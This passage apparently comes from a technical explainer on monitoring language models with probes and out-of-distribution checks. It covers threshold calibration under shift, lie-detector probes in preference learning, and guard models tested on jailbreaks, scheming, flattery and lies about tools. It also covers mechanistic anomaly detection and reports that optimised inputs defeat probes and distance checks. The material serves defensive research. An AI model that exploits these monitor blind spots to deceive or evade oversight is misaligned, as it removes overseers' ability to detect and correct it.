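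The AgentDojo test shows the effect of calibrating a threshold on data unlike the test data, since the two sets used different user tasks. From 100 harmless calibration cases, Gao could be 95% confident that the last-token probe's threshold for the 10% target would give at most 8.9% false alarms on similar cases. It gave 14 false alarms in 75 test cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.17%.

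Collecting more examples from the old source wouldn't fix this, because the formula for m assumes that new harmless inputs come from the same distribution. In the first example, unlimited calibration data would put the threshold at exactly 1.645, but 26% of harmless prompts would still exceed it after all scores rose by 1. Tehabsim and colleagues found with another detector that the source of the examples mattered as well as their number. Calibrating it on a ToxicChat sample as small as the Dolly one gave fewer false alarms on ToxicChat than calibrating it on Dolly.

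### Lie detectors in preference learning

False alarms can also make a monitor too expensive to use. In preference learning, developers train a model on judgements about which of two responses is better, and a cheap reviewer may prefer a convincing lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, studies a remedy in which a linear probe flags responses that look deceptive and only those go to expensive reviewers. With matching data and a threshold that caught 99% of lies, 34% of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's responses after training were undetected lies, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

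The probe flagged far more honest responses when it was trained on a dataset other than the preference data it was tested on. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of the lies in the preference data. For Llama, a probe trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest responses, compared with 3.7% for one trained on MASK, a set of situations that put pressure on a model to lie, and 14% for one trained on simple facts. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% with matching data to between 43% and 67% with MASK. Given 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive responses, either probe would send reviewers 900 lies, but the matched Llama probe would add 3 honest responses and the MASK-trained Qwen probe 430 to 670.

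The honest and deceptive scores must have overlapped more on the new data to produce these false alarms. A uniform shift in scores would have left the false positive rate unchanged, because the researchers set each threshold on the new data and it would have shifted too. A developer without labelled lies from that data couldn't set the threshold this way, and might miss more lies as well.

Training probes on text written by other models had a similar effect. These probes flagged more than half of Llama 8B's own honest responses at thresholds that caught most lies.

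To save money, developers can reject flagged responses instead of paying experts to review them. In one test on the 8B model, rejection worked about as well as expert review despite false positive rates of up to roughly 50%. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a high false positive rate could make rejection less effective because it penalises honest answers.

### Resetting the threshold on new data

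Resetting the threshold is simple if an operator can collect inputs from the new source and confirm that they are harmless. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reset the threshold this way in a detector of manipulated images, for five kinds of altered but harmless images. This brought false positives back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, with a target of 5%. The formula for m applies to each new source separately, so a 1% target requires at least 299 confirmed harmless examples from each.

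If the new traffic has no labels, an operator can set the threshold so that a fixed share of all of it exceeds the threshold. This works if attacks are rare, but if they make up 10% of the traffic and the threshold flags only the top 1%, it can catch at most a tenth of them. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) tested this approach on a detector of faked speech. When the new recordings contained no fakes, the threshold matched the ideal one. A version that estimates the threshold from the median and typical spread of the scores kept false alarms near 1% until fakes made up more than about 10% of the recordings.

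On a harder dataset, flagging a fixed share reduced the false positive rate from 20.2% to about 1%, but detection didn't recover because real and fake speech overlapped among the highest scores.

Another method assumes that the unlabelled scores form two groups and treats the lower group as harmless. *CyberCane* (2026) applied it to phishing detectors. On one email collection, it reduced the false positive rates of the trained comparison detectors, but the rates were still 5–10% when the target was 1%. The assumption can fail if harmful inputs are too rare to form a visible group, or if harmless inputs form two groups themselves.

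A few labels can repair the ranking as well as the threshold. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, grouped safe activations into clusters and scored each input by its distance from the nearest one. Many harmless inputs from new datasets got higher scores than harmful ones, and the AUROC was as low as 0.265 on one model. Chen and colleagues then used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data to fit a separate correction for each cluster c:

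new score = a_c × old score + b_c

Because a_c and b_c differ between clusters, the correction can change how inputs from different clusters rank against each other. AUROC rose from 0.265–0.750 to 0.962–0.986 across six models, and false positive rates fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1%. The labelled examples came from the same new datasets as the test inputs, so the correction might not work on inputs from other datasets.

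Even with labels for the new inputs, changing the threshold may not be enough. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on one dataset scored 0.701 to 0.860 on matched pairs of examples. Choosing new thresholds from labelled pairs still left error rates of 23–33%. An operator would then need a different probe, or at least different weights. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) combines the old detector with one trained on the new data. The combination helped most when new labels were scarce, and it relied more on the new detector as labels accumulated.

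Probes are easier to repair after the model changes than after the inputs change, because operators can run stored prompts through both versions of the model. Duan used such prompts, without labels, to fit a map from the new model's activations to the old model's. The map repaired all 111 degraded probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

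## Detecting that an input lies outside a tool's reliable region

Operators can reset a threshold or retrain a probe only after they notice that the inputs have changed. A check that runs on every activation could warn them sooner. Most checks compare a new activation with the tool's training activations, score how unfamiliar it is, and reject it if the score is too high. But the reliable region is where the tool makes few errors, so these checks are useful only if unfamiliar activations are also the ones on which the tool fails.

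### Distance from the training activations

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation a lies from the training mean μ, relative to how much the training activations vary in each direction:

d²(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, d² is the sum, over all coordinates, of the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the variances are 4 and 0.01. The point (4, 0) has d² = 16/4 = 4. The point (0, 0.5) is eight times nearer the mean in Euclidean distance, but it has d² = 0.25/0.01 = 25 because the training data hardly vary in that direction.

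The formula assumes that the training activations form one roughly elliptical cloud. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) relaxes this assumption by measuring the distance to the mean of the safe examples and to the mean of the unsafe ones, using a shared covariance matrix, and taking the smaller distance. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so developers have to use fewer directions or add a small constant to the variances. Extreme activations, like those at first tokens, can also distort the estimate. For example, adding one value of 1,000 to 999 ordinary values with a variance of 1 raises the variance to about 1,000, so a shift of 10 adds about 0.1 to the squared distance instead of 100.

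Even with perfect estimates, a distance check can miss a large change in one direction because it also sums the normal variation in thousands of others. If familiar activations are normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions, their squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Moving an activation by ten standard deviations in a single direction adds only 100 on average. A threshold that rejects 1% of familiar activations would catch about 11% of the moved ones. If the check used only 64 directions, including the one that changed, it would catch more than 99%.

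In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) restricted the Mahalanobis distance in image classifiers to the directions most useful for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples from that dataset, and in one classifier the best directions for one dataset worked badly for others.

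The relative Mahalanobis distance tries to reduce the influence of uninformative directions by subtracting the distance from a broad background set, such as general text:

r(a) = d²_train(a) − d²_background(a)

Suppose the background data also have variance 4 in the first coordinate but variance 1 in the second. The point (6, 0) then scores 9 − 9 = 0, since it is equally unusual in both sets, while (0, 0.5) scores 25 − 0.25 = 24.75. This assumes that the background set varies in the directions that don't matter.

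Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require a single cloud. It is the distance from a to its k-th closest training activation:

d_k(a) = ‖a − a₍ₖ₎‖

If the training values lie between −6 and −4 and between 4 and 6, a new value of 0 may equal their mean and so have a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even though the nearest training value is 4 away. Nearest-neighbour scoring assumes that ordinary distance is meaningful and that the training set covers the familiar region densely. The related local outlier factor compares how densely the training activations surround a new activation with how densely they surround its neighbours, so it can adapt to clusters of different density.

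### Reconstruction error and disagreement

A different approach compresses an activation, reconstructs it as â, and measures what was lost:

e(a) = ‖a − â‖²

With principal components, â keeps only the part of a that lies along the main directions of the training data. If a check keeps only the first coordinate in the earlier example, (0, 0.5) has an error of 0.25 and (4, 0) has none. But (40, 0) also has no error, even though it is 20 standard deviations from the mean. The check therefore misses inputs that are unusual only in how far they lie along the main directions.

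A sparse autoencoder can also supply â, because it is trained to make this same error small (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). These autoencoders usually learn from general text, so a low error means that an activation is ordinary for the language model, but it may still be unlike anything in the probe's training set.

Another option is to use the autoencoder's features directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared an image's features with the average features of the class that a classifier assigned to it, using cosine similarity averaged over several layers. With one classifier, the method wrongly accepted 26% of images from eight unfamiliar datasets at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, compared with 35% for the Mahalanobis distance. With a second classifier, its AUROC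 was only slightly better than the best alternative's.

A developer can also train K probes and measure how much their scores sₖ differ from their average s̄:

D(a) = (1/K) Σₖ (sₖ(a) − s̄(a))²

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the second coordinate is always near 0 in training. Both give (2, 0) a score of 2, but they give (2, 4) scores of 4 and 0, so the difference D rises from 0 to 4. Probes can detect unfamiliar inputs this way only if their weights differ in directions missing from the training data. Linear probes trained with a ridge penalty all give zero weight to those directions, even if each is trained on a different random sample of the same data. Training without a penalty from different random starting weights would make the probes disagree there, but it would also make their scores noisier.

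### Turning a score into a p-value

Any of these scores needs a threshold. A conformal p-value compares a new input's score s with the scores of n familiar calibration inputs that the developer didn't use to fit the check:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score s, then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, and a rule that rejects inputs with p ≤ 0.05 would reject this one. The smallest possible p with 99 scores is 0.01, so a rule with a threshold below 0.01 would never reject an input.

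*ConfHit* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and a new familiar input were equally likely to arrive in any order. If no scores are tied, the new score is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the rule rejects 5% of familiar inputs on average.

That average is taken over random draws of the calibration set. With 99 scores, about one calibration set in ten would produce a rule that rejects more than 8% of familiar inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops p-values whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the particular calibration set an operator has. Gao's alarm thresholds gave the same stronger kind of guarantee.

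Neither guarantee means that a check will detect unfamiliar inputs. A check that scored inputs at random would still produce valid p-values, but it would reject unfamiliar inputs no more often than familiar ones. Calibration can also become invalid when the model's settings change, even if the task stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets and found that this could happen after a change in quantisation or in temperature, which controls the randomness of the output.

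### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs that cause errors

Even a perfect novelty check can predict a tool's errors poorly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. In one example, an image classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of brightened ones. Given 1,000 of each, a perfect novelty check would reject all the brightened images, including 804 that the classifier classified correctly, and accept the 63 ordinary images that it got wrong.

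The 804 rejections are harmless but unfamiliar inputs that the check treated as dangerous. For a probe, these might be ordinary questions in a new language. The 63 acceptances are more dangerous because the check does not flag them. A probe's decision boundary usually passes between its two classes, so the probe can be least certain at the centre of the training data. If harmful activations cluster around 1 and harmless ones around −1, an ambiguous activation at 0 has the smallest distance from the overall mean. The probe's score would show this uncertainty, which is a reason to use the score and the distance together.

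Both miss some errors near the training data. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had not learned features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A change of policy, as in the earlier example, does not affect the activations.

### Harmful conversations unlike the training set

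The broadest recent test on language models comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe, on a set from which they had excluded seven kinds of harmful behaviour. They then added unfamiliarity scores to the guard's own score:

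combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

They set λ using only familiar data, choosing the largest value that didn't reduce detection of familiar harmful conversations. The Mahalanobis check used the guard's final-layer activations, and the perplexity check used a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations.

The table shows the percentage of conversations each combination flagged with Gemma 2 9B, at thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The ensemble takes the highest score from five guards.

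| Unfamiliar conversations | Guard | Ensemble | Guard and perplexity | Guard and Mahalanobis | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
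| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance raised the average from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include the familiar harmful conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. The ensemble didn't help because its five members gave highly correlated scores.

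The distance check therefore corrected some of the guard's misses, but not most of them, even when the activations looked distinctive. In a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mainly along one line in a two-dimensional plot of the activations, and conversations about tools and insecure code lay furthest from that line. These categories had the largest relative gains in that model, but on Gemma the best detection rate for any of them was 8.5%. Flattery and attempts to control the user lay along the familiar line, so distance added less. Perplexity can miss a false claim about a tool because the claim may contain only a few surprising words, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect.

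The guard correctly passed all 500 harmless conversations after machine translation into Swahili, but adding the Mahalanobis distance made it flag 98.4% of them. The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. If 2% of an operator's harmless traffic resembled the Swahili set, the overall false positive rate would be about 2.9%, and nearly all the conversations in that group would be flagged.

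Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the check's training data reduced the rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering average detection on the other sets. The test didn't include harmful Swahili conversations. The new examples increase the variance along the directions that separate Swahili from English, so they would also make harmful Swahili text look more familiar.

Smaller studies often report that harmful prompts are far from ordinary ones. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), the average distance between jailbreaks and normal prompts was 0.333, about twice the 0.167 between pairs of normal prompts. These averages don't give the error rate of a check based on distance, and the comparison doesn't include harmless prompts that are unusual in some other way.

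### Using distance to decide when to trust a probe

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* comes closest to testing whether distance identifies a probe's own failures. Its probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. As the distance from the training activations increases, a rule shifts weight from the probe to a fallback, the probability that the model assigned to its answer. If R is the share of training activations that lie closer to the mean than the new one does, the weights are approximately

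fallback weight = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

probe weight = 1 − fallback weight

At R = 0.2, the probe gets a weight of 0.3. Beyond the median training distance, it gets none.

To score each method, the researchers discard answers in order of predicted unreliability and measure the quality of the rest. They rescale the result so that a perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores 0. The table gives average scores for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

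| Probe's training data | Probe | Fallback | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With a moderate shift, the combination beat both of its parts on Llama, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.61 while the fallback alone scored 0.64. Averaging two different signals can improve results anyway, so the gain on Llama isn't clear evidence that distance identified the right inputs. Under larger shifts, the combination matched the fallback to two decimal places, presumably because nearly every input lay beyond the median distance. In those cases, distance detected the change of dataset well enough to avoid the probe's worst results,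 but the rule did no better than ignoring the probe.

The rule also depends on a good fallback. On long answers, the model's own probabilities were no better than chance, and combining them with the probe lowered the score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20 for Llama and to 0.03 for Gemma.

### Asking whether the model works in its usual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for familiar outputs that a model produces for unfamiliar reasons, whereas distance checks look for unusual activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, proposed the approach in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In every training example where the diamond stays on camera, it also stays in the vault. Later, the model might predict the same image for a different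 reason, such as a thief tampering with the cameras.

ARC plans to find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, for why the model predicts a stable image in the training examples. On a new input, a detector would test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. In principle, this could distinguish an unusual prompt that the model handles normally from an ordinary-looking prompt that it handles in a new way. ARC hoped it might also reveal a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and then acts differently in use.

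The proposal needs a formal definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have, and a practical way to find explanations in large models. It also has a version of the Swahili problem, because the diamond can stay in place for an unfamiliar but harmless reason, such as a guard using a new technique to stop a new kind of thief.

EleutherAI tested simpler statistical checks on "quirky" models. Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned these models to make systematic errors when a question contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained Alice. A detector fitted on the normal cases identified the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94, but it could have done so by detecting only that the name Alice was missing.

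In a harder test in its *mad research update*, EleutherAI used 16 names for each character and kept the names in the test questions out of the detector's training data. The test questions were also harder than the training questions, which added a second shift. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. A method that could also use the unlabelled test data reached 0.94, but an operator who has to catch the first anomaly can't wait for such data.

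Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B. Some of their detectors used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. Attribution is closer to ARC's idea because it measures how the model reaches an answer. The table gives the average AUROC of several detectors that had no access to test data.

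| What the detector uses | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number of features never active in training | – | 0.737 |

The results behind these averages were very uneven. On Llama, the detectors averaged at least 0.89 on each kind of arithmetic, but only about 0.5 on questions about city populations and on judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned the quirk in both cases. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on every task and model.

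Combining detectors may not help much, because many of them fail in the same settings. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the autoencoder count. It correlated at only 0.60 with that of an attribution detector, but simply combining activations and attribution still didn't improve the results.

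These detectors can also flag correct answers that a model reached by a faulty method. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance detected the faulty method slightly better when it gave the right answer (AUROC 0.750) than when the two methods disagreed (0.712). Such a flag is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, but an operator who only wants to reject wrong answers would count it as a false alarm.

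Researchers can predict errors more directly if they know how a model solves a task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) took features already shown to cause a model's answers and tested whether they could predict if an answer would be correct after changes such as typos, new languages and rephrased prompts. These features were more reliable predictors than others, and one method based on them did best on eight of ten tests. This supports ARC's focus on mechanisms, but this approach requires researchers to identify the mechanism for each task in advance.

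Deliberate evasion is a separate problem. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that probes caught most ordinary jailbreaks, but that inputs optimised to evade detection defeated both probes and distance checks.

### What to do with a rejected input

The simplest response to such an input is to abstain, meaning the tool gives no result. A steering method can abstain by leaving the activations unchanged, so the model behaves as it would without steering. A misuse monitor has no equivalent neutral option, because the operator still has to answer the user or refuse. Answering whenever the monitor abstains gives attackers a reason to write strange prompts, while refusing denies access to users with unusual but harmless requests.

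Sending the input to a second classifier, as in a cascade, avoids that choice only if the second classifier is more accurate on the rejected inputs. Its average accuracy isn't enough to establish this, as the fallback's failure on long answers shows. A text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe may fail on the same inputs, while a general language model may be able to handle the unfamiliar language or topic.

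Human reviewers can judge kinds of input that no classifier has learned, but they are slow and expensive. At the overall rate of about 2.9% in the Swahili example, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would send more than 29,000 of them to reviewers.

Collecting labels doesn't help with the current input but can prevent the same mistake later. The labels should be used to update the tool as well as the check. If a developer adds a new kind of input only to the check's reference data, the check will accept that input from then on, even if the probe still misclassifies it. Feng and colleagues could safely add harmless Swahili inputs to the reference data because the guard already handled them correctly. If a probe fails on a new language, the developer would need to retrain it and test it on that language before adding the language to the reference data.

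A developer can combine these responses, for example by sending rejected inputs to a language model, having a person label a random sample of them, and using those labels for the next update. Random sampling can catch errors that the language model makes confidently.

### Testing a check before relying on it

An evaluation should record whether the tool was right on each input and whether the check rejected it. Let e be the tool's error rate, R the share of its errors that the check rejects, and C the share of its correct results that the check rejects. The error rate among accepted inputs is

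e(1 − R) / [e(1 − R) + (1 − e)(1 − C)]

Suppose a tool is wrong on 10% of inputs, and a check rejects 60% of the inputs the tool gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. The tool then still handles 76% of inputs, and its error rate on them is 0.04/0.76, or 5.3%. If the check rejected the same share of both groups, the error rate would stay at 10% however many inputs it rejected.

Some guarantees limit the chance that the tool both accepts an input and gets it wrong. If a system accepts 50 of 1,000 inputs and gets 20 of those wrong, that chance is only 2%, but 40% of the accepted results are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore control the error rate among accepted outputs.

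Evaluations of a check for unreliable inputs should report results separately for each data source. Suppose a probe makes errors on 5% of dataset A and 40% of dataset B, and the check gives every input from A the same low score and every input from B the same high score. With equal numbers of inputs from each dataset, the check predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.75, yet within either dataset it does no better than chance. An operator could use it to decide against running the probe on B, but not to choose which of the probe's results on B to keep.

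A useful test set includes several kinds of unfamiliar input, both harmless and harmful, with whole kinds held out while the developer chooses the layer, score and threshold. The test also needs simple comparisons: rejecting the same number of inputs at random, rejecting those on which the probe is least confident, and sending everything to the fallback. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, the last comparison showed that distance added nothing under the larger shifts. Guérin and colleagues found that checks improved when they removed training examples that the classifier got wrong, since training on those examples makes the check accept inputs that cause errors.

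The number of labelled examples limits what such a test can establish, as it does with alarm thresholds. If a tool makes no errors on 30 accepted inputs of one kind, a developer can be 95% confident only that its error rate on accepted inputs of that kind is below about 10%.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that a developer can measure how often a check rejects familiar inputs but not how often it will catch unfamiliar ones, because no sample can represent every unfamiliar input. Checks for specific, known limits are easier to assess. In the paper's example, a component designed for German roads is outside Germany in half of the cases it can't handle. A location check detects 99% of those, so it catches at least 49.5% of all the cases the component can't handle. Similarly, a language detector could screen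 inputs to a probe tested only in English and French. It would miss unfamiliar topics and new kinds of lie, but developers could measure how often it detects unsupported languages.
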